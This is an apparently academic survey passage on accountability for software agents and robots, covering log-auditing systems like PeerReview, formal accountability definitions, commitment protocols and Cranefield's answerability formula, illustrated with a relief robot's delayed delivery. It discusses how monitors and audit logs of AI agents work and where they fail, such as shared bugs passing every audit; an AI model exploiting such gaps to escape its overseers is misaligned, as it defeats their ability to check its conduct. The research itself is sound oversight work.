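The judge names two parties in the third verdict because the hospital may have refused four boxes or the drone may never have offered them. If the protocol required no signatures, the judge could conclude only dis(W) ∨ dis(D) ∨ dis(H). That verdict is fair and, in a weak sense, complete, but it would do little to help anyone recover the medicine. Designers must therefore specify how precise the verdict must be for each kind of failure. The strictest level, individual accountability, requires the judge to name at least one particular culprit.

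A complete judge does not have to catch everyone who broke the rules. If the warehouse loaded six boxes and persuaded the drone to sign for ten, the judge would correctly blame the drone, but the warehouse would escape blame.

Küsters and colleagues also prove that verifiability is a restricted form of accountability. *Automated Analysis of Accountability* explains more simply that verifiability requires only that someone can detect that a goal has failed, while accountability requires finding out who caused the failure. The hospital can verify the delivery by counting the boxes.

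This approach handles accidents poorly. If a gust of wind blew four boxes off an honest drone, the judge would see the evidence in the second row and unfairly blame the drone. The designer would have to add a rule about accidents and a way to prove that one had happened. A related definition, used by the protocol-checking program Tamarin, avoids this problem by assuming that every violation of the goal involves at least one party that deviated from the protocol. That assumption is reasonable for counting votes but much less so for driving through an earthquake zone, where the goal can be violated even if every party follows the protocol.

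### How PeerReview catches a faulty computer

The drone example depends on every party collecting signatures. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, had already built a system that does this automatically for networks whose computers, or nodes, belong to owners who may not trust each other. It works in seven steps:

1. Each node has its own secret key for signing messages, so it can't later deny having sent them or pretend to be another node.
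2. Each node keeps a log of every message it sends or receives. An entry includes a hash, a short code computed from the contents of that entry and the hash before it.
3. Whenever a node sends or acknowledges a message, it attaches a signed copy of its latest hash. This commits it to everything in its log up to that point.
4. The recipients forward these signed hashes to the node's witnesses, which are other nodes assigned to check it.
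5. The witnesses regularly request the log. They feed the recorded inputs into a reference copy of the node's software and compare the outputs with those in the log.
6. If the outputs differ, or the log doesn't match the signed hashes, the witnesses have proof of a fault and the node is "exposed". If the node doesn't respond, it is only "suspected" until it does.
7. Other nodes can fetch the evidence and check it for themselves.

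The hash for entry *k* is

*h*ₖ = H(*h*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *s*ₖ ‖ *t*ₖ ‖ H(*c*ₖ)),

where *s*, *t* and *c* are the entry's sequence number, type and content, H is the function that computes the code, and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. Changing an old entry changes every later hash, and these will no longer match the copies that other nodes hold.

Step 4 catches a node that keeps two logs. In Haeberlen and colleagues' example, a node has ten units of storage to lend. It lends eight to one client and five to another, and keeps a separate log for each. Either log looks correct on its own, but the witnesses will find that no single log matches all the hashes the node has signed.

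The system's guarantees resemble fairness and completeness. No correct node is ever exposed, or suspected forever. If a node's misbehaviour affects a correct node through the messages it sends, every correct node will eventually expose or permanently suspect the culprit or a faulty accomplice. These guarantees hold only if messages between correct nodes eventually arrive and every faulty node has at least one correct witness. In a network of 1,000 nodes of which up to a tenth may be faulty, each node needs 100 witnesses to be certain that one is correct. By Haeberlen and colleagues' formula, eight are enough if a 1 in 100,000 chance that some node has only faulty witnesses is acceptable.

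Proving that a node has failed to act is harder. A silent node may be broken, dishonest or slow, so PeerReview only marks it as suspected. *Accountable Liveness* (2025) proves that this difficulty is partly unavoidable. In a standard model of networks with unpredictable delays, no protocol that stays safe when all its nodes are honest can also guarantee to identify the nodes that stall it, unless its designers make further assumptions about timing. A relief operator has the same problem when a robot stops transmitting, because the robot may only be out of radio range.

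PeerReview also can't check whether a node's reports about the outside world are true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Only other weather stations or a satellite image could disprove the report. Because the witnesses compare a node with a reference copy, an error in that copy counts as correct behaviour. A fleet in which every robot had the same bug would therefore pass every audit, so Nissenbaum's second barrier remains.

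Replay requires software that always gives the same output for the same input. Many AI models generate text partly at random, so a witness would also need a record of the random choices. Even then, a successful replay would show that a robot had run the approved model, not that the model's decision was sensible.

### Punishment with no questions asked

PeerReview identifies culprits and leaves others to decide what to do with them. *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, 2011) takes almost the opposite approach. It calls a party accountable for obeying a policy if, whenever the party violates the policy, there is some chance that it "is, or could be, punished". This definition doesn't require anyone to explain anything, or even to know who the violator is.

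Punishment, in their sense, leaves violators worse off than they would have been without the violation. It is "mediated" if some later event, such as a court sentence, brings it about. For example, Bob steals a rare book, sells it for $5,000 and then wins $10,000 in a lottery. A fine punishes him only if it exceeds $5,000, because the right comparison is with a Bob who never stole the book but still won the lottery. The fine must also result from the theft, so a charge he would have had to pay anyway doesn't punish him for stealing.

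Punishment can also be "automatic", as in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The policy is that bidders bid what the item is worth to them. Someone who values a painting at €100 but bids €120 will pay €110 if that is the highest rival bid. If they bid only €80, they may lose to a rival's bid of €90 and miss the chance to buy the painting for less than it is worth to them. A dishonest bid never helps the bidder and sometimes leaves them worse off, so violators lose on average, although nobody else learns of the violation.

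The delivery driver from principal-agent theory would also be accountable in this sense, because if the punctuality bonus is above €50, a driver who skips the road check is worse off on average, even if the firm never finds out.

The definition shows that a system can discourage violations without tracking everyone's identity, which matters to people who value privacy. But it is too broad. If a town's policy is to drive slowly in winter, an icy road punishes violators automatically, yet few people would say that drivers are accountable to the ice. Feigenbaum and colleagues concede that the word suggests answerability, and *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life* raises the possibility of calling the general idea "deterrence". That name would be better because the mathematics would be just as useful and "accountability" could still mean something connected with giving an account.

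### Audits of agents built on language models

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, bring the older tradition of logs and verdicts to software agents built on language models, which can send emails, delete files and make payments. They define accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is the property that makes this possible, and it has five dimensions. S1's record could fall short on each of them:

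| Dimension | Auditor's question | Possible gap in S1's record |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | S1 changed route, but the new route is missing |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The first route and the meeting with C3 are missing |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | The age of the map is missing |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The source of S1's orders is missing |
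| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Anyone could have edited it unnoticed |

An audit of a policy has three possible results: comply, violate and undecidable. If S1 never recorded the age of its map, an auditor could not decide from its record whether it had obeyed its norm on mapping missions, however much else it had stored. Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, but it is a useful warning that a long log is not necessarily a good one.

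A scan of six well-known open-source projects found 617 security weaknesses, 44% of them critical. Most involved tools that accepted a language model's instructions without checking them. This is indirect evidence about accountability, because a program can be insecure and still keep good records, or be secure and keep poor ones.

The second set of results is more encouraging. The program Aegis checks each action before a software agent carries it out, and writes a signed log with chained hashes, much as PeerReview does. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Delay is therefore a poor reason not to keep such records, at least for actions that pass through a single checkpoint. Aegis did less well at recording who had delegated a task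 to whom, which an auditor needs to know to deal with the problem of many hands.

The third experiment tested what an auditor can recover without logs. Nian and colleagues hid statistical signals in the text produced by each of four to six software agents, then used the signals to identify which agent wrote what. They attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly in the main test, but accuracy fell to 22% to 24% in a test that removed all identifying labels. Other methods did worse. Even the better figures are too low for a judge who must never blame an innocent party, so the technique is more useful for deciding whom to investigate than for deciding who is to blame.

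Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves, and they have not yet measured all five dimensions together on one working system. Their method covers only rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval", and cannot yet handle a rule against revealing anything that might identify a customer.

### Proof without reasons

A system can satisfy every definition since Küsters and colleagues' without anyone giving a reason for what they did. A PeerReview node passes if its outputs match the reference copy, a dishonest bidder loses money without having to explain anything, and Nian and colleagues' auditor checks what happened and who was responsible, but not why. In Bovens's terms, these systems provide information and judgement but omit the debate that comes between them. Nissenbaum would probably have recognised in them only part of the accountability she worried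 about losing.

Computer scientists can reply that their definitions are testable. An engineer can alter an old log entry, or make a node lend thirteen units when it has ten, and check whether the witnesses detect and expose it. Tamarin can search an entire protocol for a run in which the judge would reach the wrong verdict. When Küsters and colleagues applied their definition to existing protocols, they found unexpected weaknesses, and in one case a protocol that was unusable in practice until they repaired it. A similar test is hard to imagine for Bovens's requirement that an official "explain and justify" conduct, because people can disagree about whether a justification is good enough.

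This is good evidence that the definitions are useful, but it doesn't show that they are sufficient. Engineers can test them so thoroughly because they cover only conduct that an existing rule clearly permits or forbids. They are best used to specify the evidence needed to support an account. S1's claim that its map was two hours old is much more credible if a signed log confirms it, and a skilful explanation can't replace that log.

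### What a judge would find in S1's log

A witness who replayed S1's log would find no fault, because the reference copy, given the same map, message from C3 and norm, would take the same route and request no mapping mission. Any judge who blamed S1 for the delay would therefore be unfair in Küsters and colleagues' sense. Feigenbaum and colleagues' definition concerns only what would happen to S1 if it broke a rule, and it broke none here.

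Haeberlen and colleagues anticipated such cases. They distinguish the letter of the law from its spirit, and note that their system, PeerReview, can detect only breaches of the letter. If users of a shared storage system may declare how much space they will contribute, and may declare zero, PeerReview can't expose the freeloaders who do so. The designers have to set a minimum first. The operator fixed its rule in the same way, by cutting the age limit for maps to an hour. After that change, a robot that used a two-hour-old map for an important delivery after an earthquake, without requesting a new one, would be breaking a rule, and a witness could prove it.

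S1 does not have to answer for the original delay here. The operator does not have to answer for postponing the drones' maintenance either, because the norm that made consulting a technician compulsory came only after the drones had failed.

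## Multi-agent systems: commitments, roles and reports of failure

A witness who checks a log can only show that someone broke a rule, so somebody has to write the rules first. Researchers on multi-agent systems have paid more attention to writing the rules. They specify what each software agent, person or organisation owes the others, and some researchers include explanations among these obligations.

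### Expectations before failures

*The Thing Itself Speaks* (Chopra and Singh, 2014) treats accountability as a relation between two parties that exists before anything goes wrong. One party has a legitimate expectation of the other, and so has standing to complain if the other doesn't meet it. For example, a patient expects a hospital to keep medical records private. If the records leak, the patient can demand an explanation from the hospital, whether the culprit was a nurse or an attacker nobody can trace.

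In *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, Chopra and Singh reject definitions of accountability based on tracing actions, including Haeberlen's. They argue that tracing is neither necessary nor sufficient. A patient whose records leak can hold the hospital to account without tracing the leak. If Alice gets Bob to break a rule for her, a log may show only what Bob did, but Alice is still accountable. Chopra and Singh also say that accountability is meaningless if the account-taker can't observe the thing it concerns. This is compatible with their claim that tracing isn't necessary, as long as the patient can find out that the records leaked, even if nobody can find out how.

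An expectation doesn't create accountability until the organisation recognises it. In some offices the last person to leave a meeting room turns off the lights. This is only a convention until the office declares it a rule, and then whoever leaves last is accountable for the lights.

Chopra and Singh distinguish five kinds of accountability requirement. The first three examples below come from their main illustration, a system for scheduling meetings.

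| Kind | Example | Account-giver |
|---|---|---|
| Practical commitment (a promise) | An invitee who accepts will attend | Invitee |
| Dialectical commitment (a claim that something is true) | The meeting has a useful purpose | Initiator |
| Prohibition | No meetings before 10 a.m. or after 3 p.m. | Initiator |
| Authorisation | A client may visit a restricted factory | Factory owner |
| Power (an ability to change what parties owe each other) | A purchaser may cancel an order with notice | Manufacturer |

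The party that grants an authorisation or a power is accountable for it. If a guard turns away a client whom the factory owner has authorised to visit, the client can complain to the owner.

The scheduling software is missing from the last column because Chopra and Singh allow only people and organisations to be account-givers. If the software loses an invitation, somebody such as the IT operator has to answer for it.

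### Keeping and breaking commitments

Chopra and Singh (2016), in *From Social Machines to Social Protocols*, write a commitment as

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result),

which means that the debtor promises the creditor to bring about the result if the condition comes to hold. The debtor is the account-giver and the creditor is the account-taker. The invitee's promise is then

C(invitee, initiator, invitee accepts, invitee attends).

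Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2018), in *Computational Accountability in MAS Organizations with ADOPT*, use the same notation and list the states a commitment can be in. For the meeting, they would be:

| What happens | State of the commitment |
|---|---|
| The invitee hasn't replied | Conditional: the invitee need not attend |
| The invitee accepts | Detached: the invitee now has to attend |
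| The invitee attends | Satisfied (also called discharged) |
| The invitee accepts but stays away | Violated |
| The invitee declines | Expired |
| The initiator calls the meeting off | Ended, because the creditor has released the debtor |

A designer also has to add a deadline, because otherwise a program can't tell an absent invitee from a late one.

One party's action can change what other parties have to do. In a longer example by Chopra and Singh, a school has promised a health commission that it will ask for the immunisation records of every child who registers. When Alessia registers her child Paul, the school has to ask her for his records. The school discharges its commitment by asking, and Alessia then has to produce either the records or a doctor's exemption. She discharges her own commitment by sending the records.

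Commitments are well suited to a requirement specification because anyone who sees the messages can work out these states without knowing how the school's software works. Suppose the school's program skips the request for children over 14 whose parents say they have been immunised. A tester can catch this from the messages alone, which will show a registration with no request after it.

A violation gives the creditor grounds to ask for an explanation, but a sanction may or may not follow. In *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, Chopra and Singh (2018) describe a nurse who is forbidden to give controlled drugs without a prescription but gives one to a patient who is about to die. The nurse still has to explain this and may deserve a reward. Chopra and Singh argue that a fixed penalty could remove accountability, since a nurse who has paid it no longer has to explain anything.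 This is a good objection to definitions like Feigenbaum and colleagues', which require only punishment, but it applies only where the penalty replaces the explanation, and a hospital could require both.

The evidence that writing down such requirements helps an organisation is thin. Chopra and Singh reanalysed a study of a 501-bed hospital that had trouble transferring patients between departments. Nurses near the end of a shift sometimes failed to report a free bed, because reporting it would mean an hour of cumbersome work. Chopra and Singh propose that the department commit to reporting each bed as soon as it is free. They admit that this wouldn't guarantee compliance, but it would give the hospital grounds to ask for an explanation. They did not try the change in the hospital, and nurses who were already supposed to report free beds might well have carried on as before.

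### Five principles for joining an organisation

A commitment is of little use if the debtor can't keep it. In many multi-agent systems, an organisation assigns goals to whichever software agent takes on a role. The agent may not have known about a goal when it joined, and may have no plan for achieving it. The organisation can't inspect the agent to see what it can do. If the goal isn't achieved, it is hard to tell whether the organisation or the agent was responsible.

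Matteo Baldoni, Cristina Baroglio, Roberto Micalizio, Stefano Tedeschi and others at the University of Turin have worked on this problem for years. Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio, in *The AThOS Project*, propose five principles:

1. Everything that members may have to account for happens within one organisation.
2. A software agent can join only by taking a role that the organisation defines.
3. It must know what powers come with the role before taking it.
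4. It is accountable only for goals that it has explicitly accepted.
5. It must be able to tell the organisation what it needs to achieve a goal, and the organisation can accept or reject the request.

In their example, one worker has to fill a wall and another has agreed to paint it white for a fixed price. The first worker uses up some dark filler from an earlier job, so the painter doesn't have enough paint. It is hard to hold either worker accountable, because nobody had told the first that the colour mattered. Under the fifth principle, the painter would have asked for a white wall before accepting the job, and the organisation would have added this to the first worker's goal. The first worker would then be accountable for using dark filler.

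The fifth principle also covers members that ask for too little. When a software agent states what resources it needs, it declares that it can achieve the goal with them. If it can't, it is accountable for the failure even if the goal was impossible from the start, because the organisation relied on the declaration. Similarly, the first member in a sequence to miss its goal is accountable for all the later goals that depended on it.

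The 2018 paper turns these principles into an exchange of messages called ADOPT. If a robot needed a fresh map to make a delivery, the exchange would go roughly as follows:

1. The organisation asks whether the robot can make the delivery.
2. The robot replies that it can if it gets a fresh map.
3. The organisation accepts this condition, and so commits itself to supplying the map once the robot has agreed to go.
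4. The organisation requests the delivery and the robot agrees, which creates the commitment C(robot, organisation, map supplied, delivery made).

If the map never comes, the organisation has violated its commitment and the robot's commitment expires. The organisation is therefore an account-giver too.

The fourth principle leaves a gap, because a robot that has agreed only to make a delivery breaks no commitment if it blocks a rescue. Baldoni and colleagues call the duty not to get in other members' way "negative accountability" and leave it for later work.

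### How accounts combine

*Accountability in multi-agent organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on the accounts themselves. In its model, two parties make an accountability agreement that settles who gives the account, who may ask for it and when, which task it concerns, and what form it takes. The agreement resembles a commitment, but the debtor in a commitment has to bring about its result, whereas an account-giver only has to report on the task, which someone else may carry out.

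A right to ask is worth little if the account-giver doesn't know the answer. Baldoni and colleagues therefore also require the account-giver to be able to find out. In their example, a customer who has ordered bread may ask Harold, the owner of a bakery, about the whole process. Harold does none of the work, so he needs accounts from his staff:

- Harold accounts to the customer for the whole process.
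  - Mike accounts to Harold for kneading the dough.
  - Bart accounts to Harold for heating the oven and baking.
  - Sheila accounts to Harold for selling the bread.

Every branch of this tree must end with someone who is responsible for the task there. If nobody were responsible for the oven, Harold could promise the customer a full account but couldn't give one, so by this definition he wouldn't be accountable for the whole process. Baldoni and colleagues prove that, when a tree meets the condition, there is a chain of accounts from whoever performs each subtask to the person at the top. This partly remedies the problem of many hands, because the customer only has to know Harold. However, the proof doesn't guarantee that the accounts are true, so Mike could lie about the flour and Harold would pass the lie on to the customer.

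### From a report of failure to a recovery

For Baldoni and colleagues, an account is a sequence of events that are relevant to a task. To decide whether the events amount to a failure, they calculate what remains of the task after each one. If *u* is the task and *e* is an event, *u*/*e* is what still has to happen. Suppose Bart has to heat the oven before he bakes, which they would write as heat · bake. Then

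(heat · bake)/heat = bake,

(heat · bake)/bake = 0.

In the first line, Bart has heated the oven and only has to bake. In the second, he has baked in a cold oven, and the 0 means that he can no longer complete the task as specified. An account that reduces the task to 0 is evidence of a failure.

The designer can then extend the task so that it can be finished either as planned or by following the failure with a suitable recovery. Baldoni and colleagues prove that the extended task will end acceptably after the failure, and that the account will reach whoever is in charge of the recovery. The first result is weaker than it sounds because they define a recovery as something that overcomes the failure's effects, so the designer still has to foresee the failure and find a recovery that works.

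In one example, a contractor preparing a building site has to report any failure to an engineer without being asked. If the site has flooded, the engineer has the water removed and construction continues. If the contractor has found archaeological remains, the engineer has them removed and the contractor tries again. The agreement prescribes no response to other problems, such as contaminated soil.

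*Reimagining Robust Distributed Systems through Accountable MAS* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the account leads to a graded response. A factory robot learns that a delivery of metal plates is late and asks the robot on the feed belt how many plates are left. If five to ten are left, the first robot cuts production to 70% of normal speed. If two to four are left, it cuts production to 30%, and if one or none is left, it stops.

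### Two trucks in JaCaMo

The Turin group programmed these examples in JaCaMo, a platform for building organisations of software agents. A designer using JaCaMo defines the roles and divides the organisation's goals into missions. Software agents commit to missions, and JaCaMo then issues obligations to them when it is time to act. Baldoni and colleagues added accountability agreements to this. One of their three scenarios in the 2022 paper is close to S1's case:

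1. Two software agents, Alice and Bob, each drive a truck to the same construction site. Their mission includes reaching the site, asking about delays and explaining them.
2. Bob doesn't arrive on time. JaCaMo registers an unfulfilled obligation, which gives Alice the right to ask why.
3. Alice's program has a plan for this event, so it sends a request.
4. JaCaMo issues an obligation for Bob to answer. Under the agreement, the answer must contain a reason and a list of the roads affected.
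5. Bob supplies both, and Alice avoids those roads.

The same method works for good news. If Bob arrives early, Alice can ask which quiet roads he used.

Someone also has to program Bob to answer. In *Accountability and Agents for Engineering Business Processes*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues recommend writing two plans for each responsibility, one for doing the work and one for sending an explanation to the account-taker if the work isn't done. The programmer then has to consider failure while writing the plan for doing the work.

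The 2022 paper contains four proofs and code for the three scenarios, but no experiment. Baldoni and colleagues didn't compare how often organisations recover with and without these agreements, or measure how much extra work programmers must do to include them. The 2021 paper says that accountability adds no significant computing cost, but gives no figures. The scenarios are good evidence that a programmer can build such duties into software, but they give little indication of how much more reliable a large system would become.

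### Accountable but not to blame

Bob has to explain the delay even if a landslide caused it. Baldoni and colleagues stress that an account-giver is not necessarily to blame, and that treating accountability as a search for culprits wastes information that others could use. A sanction might teach a driver to be punctual, but it wouldn't tell Alice which road was blocked.

Other researchers have tried to define these notions separately. In *Reasoning about responsibility in autonomous systems*, Vahid Yazdanpanah and colleagues distinguish forward-looking from backward-looking responsibility, and say that blame, accountability and liability also need definitions software can use. They are particularly concerned with "responsibility gaps", in which a group is responsible for something but each member's share is unclear.

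An example adapted by Chopra and Singh shows why accountability and blame need different definitions. A lender's algorithm rejects creditworthy black applicants, although it uses no criterion related to race. A regulator calls the lender to account and finds that it neither foresaw this result nor acted negligently. The lender was accountable because it was subject to the rules on fair lending, but it wasn't to blame. The regulator can still tighten the rules, or require lenders to monitor their decisions and report every quarter.

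### What Cranefield and Oren find missing

Cranefield and Oren object that the Turin group's work covers only the information stage of accountability, in systems that someone designs as a whole. It omits what Bovens calls the debate and judgement stages. Alice can learn which roads were blocked, but can't ask why Bob didn't leave earlier unless a designer has provided for that question. Designers can do this for a bakery, but much less easily for a relief fleet whose members come from different countries and meet for the first time after an earthquake.

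Baldoni and colleagues can answer that they design only the organisation, whose members may be programs written by strangers. They assume that nobody can inspect these programs and that any of them may ignore an obligation. ADOPT even lets a newcomer negotiate its goals. This answers part of the objection, but every newcomer must still understand the organisation's roles, messages and forms of account. The answer also doesn't address failures that no designer foresaw, such as the drone's crash in the cold.

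Baldoni and colleagues' answer about the missing stages is weaker. The earlier papers describe a body that receives information, puts actions in context and passes judgement, but they leave out sanctions. In the 2022 model, an account-taker keeps the right to ask again after it receives an answer. But the answer still has to fit the agreed form, and repeating a question does not amount to debate. Baldoni and colleagues see their work as complementary to that of Cranefield and colleagues, who study how a software agent should produce an answer but not how an organisation should pass it to whoever can act on it. The two do seem complementary, since a good explanation is of little use if it reaches the wrong party.

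### S1's duties in such an organisation

If the relief fleet had been an organisation of this kind, S1 would have accepted its mission by making a commitment such as

C(S1, operator, supplies loaded, supplies in zone X by the deadline).

When the robots S1 and C3 met, they agreed that S1 would take a longer route. But C3 wasn't the creditor of S1's commitment, so it couldn't release S1 from the deadline. S1 would have had to ask the operator, unless the commitment already made an exception for rescues.

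S1 also needed a reliable map for the new route. If it set off with the two-hour-old map without asking for a better one, then by the fifth principle it declared that map good enough and has to answer for that. This is harsher than the verdict of a witness who replayed S1's log and found no fault. Even if its norm didn't allow it to request a mapping mission, S1 could have told the operator that it needed a newer map and let the operator decide whether to make an exception.

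S1's most useful duty would have been to report the obstacle as soon as it met it. The agreement might read as follows:

| Part of the agreement | Content |
|---|---|
| Account-giver | S1 |
| Account-taker | Operator |
| Condition | S1 can't reach zone X by the deadline |
| Task | Delivery to zone X |
| Form of the account | Cause, location, expected delay, age of the map |
| Recovery | Send the urgent supplies by drone |

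An engineer could test this by blocking a simulated road and checking that the report reaches the operator with the right location. In the original story, the operator sent a drone only after hours of delay. With this agreement, the drone could have left while S1 was still waiting for the debris to be cleared, and the wounded would have received their supplies sooner.

The operator's other response, cutting the age limit for maps, falls outside the Turin group's model, because the group aims to complete the task despite a failure and not to change the norms. Chopra and Singh do want violations and bad outcomes to lead to new norms. For example, if a doctor exempts a child from immunisation for a medical reason that isn't on the official list, the authorities may later add it. However, Chopra and Singh would object to the first line of the table, because they allow only people and organisations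 to be account-givers. Under their definition, whoever sent S1 to the earthquake zone would owe the operator a report.

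## A proposed list of requirements for accountable software agents

An organisation can require a robot to explain a delay, but the robot's program must be able to produce the explanation. In a paper presented in Bergen in December 2018, Cranefield and colleagues surveyed definitions of accountability from several fields and proposed five properties that would allow a software agent to take part in an accountability relationship. This seems to be the only direct attempt so far to turn those definitions into a list of requirements for software.

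### Programs with beliefs, desires and intentions

The five properties are meant for programs that do practical reasoning, which means working out what to do. The best-known design for such programs is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, based on a model that the philosopher Michael Bratman proposed to explain how people act. Rao and Georgeff turned this model into a formal theory and a software design, as *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (2021) recounts. A BDI program's beliefs are what it takes to be true, its desires are what it would like to achieve, and its intentions are the desires it has committed to pursuing. The programmer usually supplies a library of plans, each with a condition that must hold before the program may use it.

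*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of a program whose goal is to get coffee and which has three plans for doing so. The kitchen has free but poor coffee and requires a staff card. A colleague, Ann, has decent coffee in her office, but only when she is there. A shop sells good but expensive coffee. If the program believes that Ann is out, it rules out her office and chooses between the kitchen and the shop according to its preferences.

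S1 could work in the same way. It would have a desire to deliver supplies, a belief that its map was two hours old and an intention to take a certain route. Because these are separate items in its memory, it could look them up when the operator asked. Software agents built on language models often have no such items, so the list is harder to apply to them.

### What the five properties require

Cranefield and colleagues say they based the list on the literature they surveyed, but they cite particular sources for only the last two properties. Readers have to infer the origins of the first three from the survey.

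A program is *expectation-aware* if it understands when others come to expect something of it, for example through a norm or a commitment. It must also expect to be held to account after a failure, and consider this when deciding what to do. The first part resembles Chopra and Singh's account of commitments. The second comes from writers such as Mulgan and Bovens, who see accountability partly as a way to control conduct.

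*Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) describes a program that could pass part of a test for this property. A user can ask it which rules it tries to follow, which it broke and why. It can also describe what it could have done instead and which rules that would have broken. But a program might list its rules perfectly and still ignore them when planning, so a tester should also change what S1 is required to do and check whether its plans change. For example, if the operator requires S1 to report every delay within ten minutes, S1 should start to avoid long stretches without radio coverage.

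An *answerable* program can answer questions about its past decisions within an agreed scope. Since the questions may come much later, it must keep the information it needs to answer them. Answerability resembles explainability in computer science, but it also requires a particular account-taker with a right to ask. This property follows Thomas Schillemans's summary of research in six disciplines, in which accountability means giving answers to others with a legitimate claim. Cranefield and colleagues' formula, explained below, is a basis for testing answerability.

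An *argumentative* program can take part in a longer dialogue in which an account-taker challenges its beliefs, plans, norms and values. This corresponds to Bovens's debate stage. *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) shows how one might test part of this requirement. Two participants each have their own version of what a BDI program perceived, believed and did. One asks why the program took or didn't take some action, and the other names the plan behind it. The first can then accept this answer, say that a different plan should have had priority, or ask why the program chose the plan. The last question leads back to the program's beliefs and whatever caused them.

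In one of Dennis and Oren's examples, a planetary rover stops at a waypoint instead of driving on. The questioner believes the terrain was safe from time 6 to time 16. The rover replies that it perceived unsafe terrain at time 15, which explains why it stopped. Dennis and Oren prove that these dialogues always end, because the questions keep moving back to earlier moments. They also prove that if the participants disagree about an action, some dialogue will uncover the underlying disagreement about a plan, its priority or a perception. A tester could give the questioner a different map from S1's and check that the dialogue finds the difference.

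The method can locate disagreements but not settle them, which is an important limitation. In another example, the participants discover that they disagree about whether inspecting a wall takes priority over inspecting barrels, and the dialogue stops there. A dialogue between S1 and the operator would have found nothing to dispute, because they agreed about the age of the map and what the norm required, even though the operator thought the norm was wrong. Dennis and Oren also generated their samples with two programs, and their proofs assume that neither participant makes a mistake in reasoning, which a tired operator might do.

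A *meta-cognitive* program can change how it reasons after an accountability dialogue. On its principal's advice, it may have to update its plans, its way of choosing between them, its response to failures, its norms or its values. Despite the name, Cranefield and colleagues don't require the program to monitor its own thinking. They cite work on self-improving programs, but they seem to include this property because of Bovens's point that accountability helps organisations learn.

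This is fairly simple to test. After the operator cuts the age limit for maps to an hour, a tester can repeat the mission with a two-hour-old map and check that S1 now requests a mapping mission. The tester should also check that S1 still gives way to rescues, and that it refuses norm changes from anyone without authority over it, since a robot that changed its norms for anyone who complained would be dangerous.

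The fifth property applies only when a program's actions affect people. A *value-aware* program records how important different human values are to its organisation, partners or clients, and uses this when it makes decisions. The property draws on Virginia Dignum's principles for responsible AI and on *No Pizza for You*, an earlier paper on choosing plans by values, in which Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues argue that a program needs to understand its user's value priorities to support the user well. To test S1, the operator could offer it a slow, safe route and a faster one through a crowded camp. S1 should choose the slow route when the operator ranks safety above speed, and the fast one when the operator reverses the ranking. Passing this test would show that S1 follows a ranking, but not that the ranking is good.

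### Answerability as a formula

Cranefield and colleagues express only the second property as a formula. (Their abstract says that they formalise "responsibility", which shows how easily even specialists confuse these words.) They write the property as answerable(ag, at, QL, S, δt, rt), which holds if every question q that meets a certain condition creates an obligation. The condition is

PREV(ask(at, ag, q)) ∧ in_scope(q, QL, S),

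where ∧ means "and". The obligation that follows from it is

O(valid_reply(ag, at, q, S, δt) < now + rt).

In words, whenever the account-taker has just asked a question within the agreed scope, the account-giver must send a valid reply before the deadline. The other symbols are as follows, with invented values for S1:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for S1 |
|---|---|---|
| ag | Account-giver | S1 |
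| at | Account-taker | Operator |
| q | A question | "Which condition for requesting a mapping mission was not met?" |
| QL | Query language, in which the account-taker must write questions | Statements with a blank for S1 to fill in |
| S | Scope, the subjects the questions may cover | Routes, maps and mapping requests |
| δt | Look-back period | 48 hours |
| rt | Time allowed for a reply | 60 seconds |
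| PREV(a) | Action a led to the present state | The operator has just asked q |
| O(a < t) | An obligation to do a before time t | S1 must reply in time |
| now | The moment the obligation arises | Tuesday, 14:00 |

If the operator asks the question at 14:00 on Tuesday, S1 has to reply before 14:01, and the question can cover its reasoning since 14:00 on Sunday. S1 does not have to answer a question about its battery, because that is outside the scope. The two parties may agree on the query language and scope, or somebody may impose them.

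The designer has to choose the look-back period carefully, because a longer period covers harm that takes time to appear but requires more storage. The mapping drones failed some days after the operator postponed their maintenance, so with a 48-hour period the supervisor probably could not have questioned the operator about the postponement.

The formula includes no consequences for an account-giver that misses the deadline or refuses to reply, so on its own it describes what Fox calls soft accountability.

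### When a reply is valid

The validity of a reply depends on the full trace of S1's reasoning during the look-back period, including options it rejected and actions that failed. Cranefield and colleagues call this trace τ. They write σ for a way of filling in the blanks in a question, so σ(q) is the completed statement. A reply is valid in either of two cases:

1. No way of filling in the blanks gives a statement that follows from the trace, and the account-giver replies that it has no answer.
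2. The completed statement follows from the trace, and the account-giver supplies reasons from the trace without which the statement would no longer follow.

If ⊨ means "entails" and ⊭ means "does not entail", the second case is

τ ⊨ σ(q), τ = reasons ∪ rest, rest ⊭ σ(q).

Here τ is only the part of the trace that is relevant to the question and scope. The reasons and the rest of τ must not overlap. Cranefield and colleagues don't know whether relevance can be defined precisely. If it can't, they would use the whole trace.

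Suppose that S1's trace contains five facts:

- **F1:** the latest map was two hours old.
- **F2:** the norm allows a mapping request only if the delivery's priority is above 5 and the map is at least 24 hours old.
- **F3:** the delivery had priority 7.
- **F4:** the battery was 80% full.
- **F5:** C3 was on the direct route.

The operator asks which of the norm's conditions was not met. S1 might give any of these replies:

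| Answer | Reasons | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| The map's age | F1, F2 | Yes. F3, F4 and F5 don't give this answer on their own. |
| The map's age | F4 | No. The other four facts still give the answer without F4. |
| The priority | F2, F3 | No. A priority of 7 is above 5, so the answer doesn't follow. |

S1 would also break its obligation if it sent the first reply after 90 seconds.

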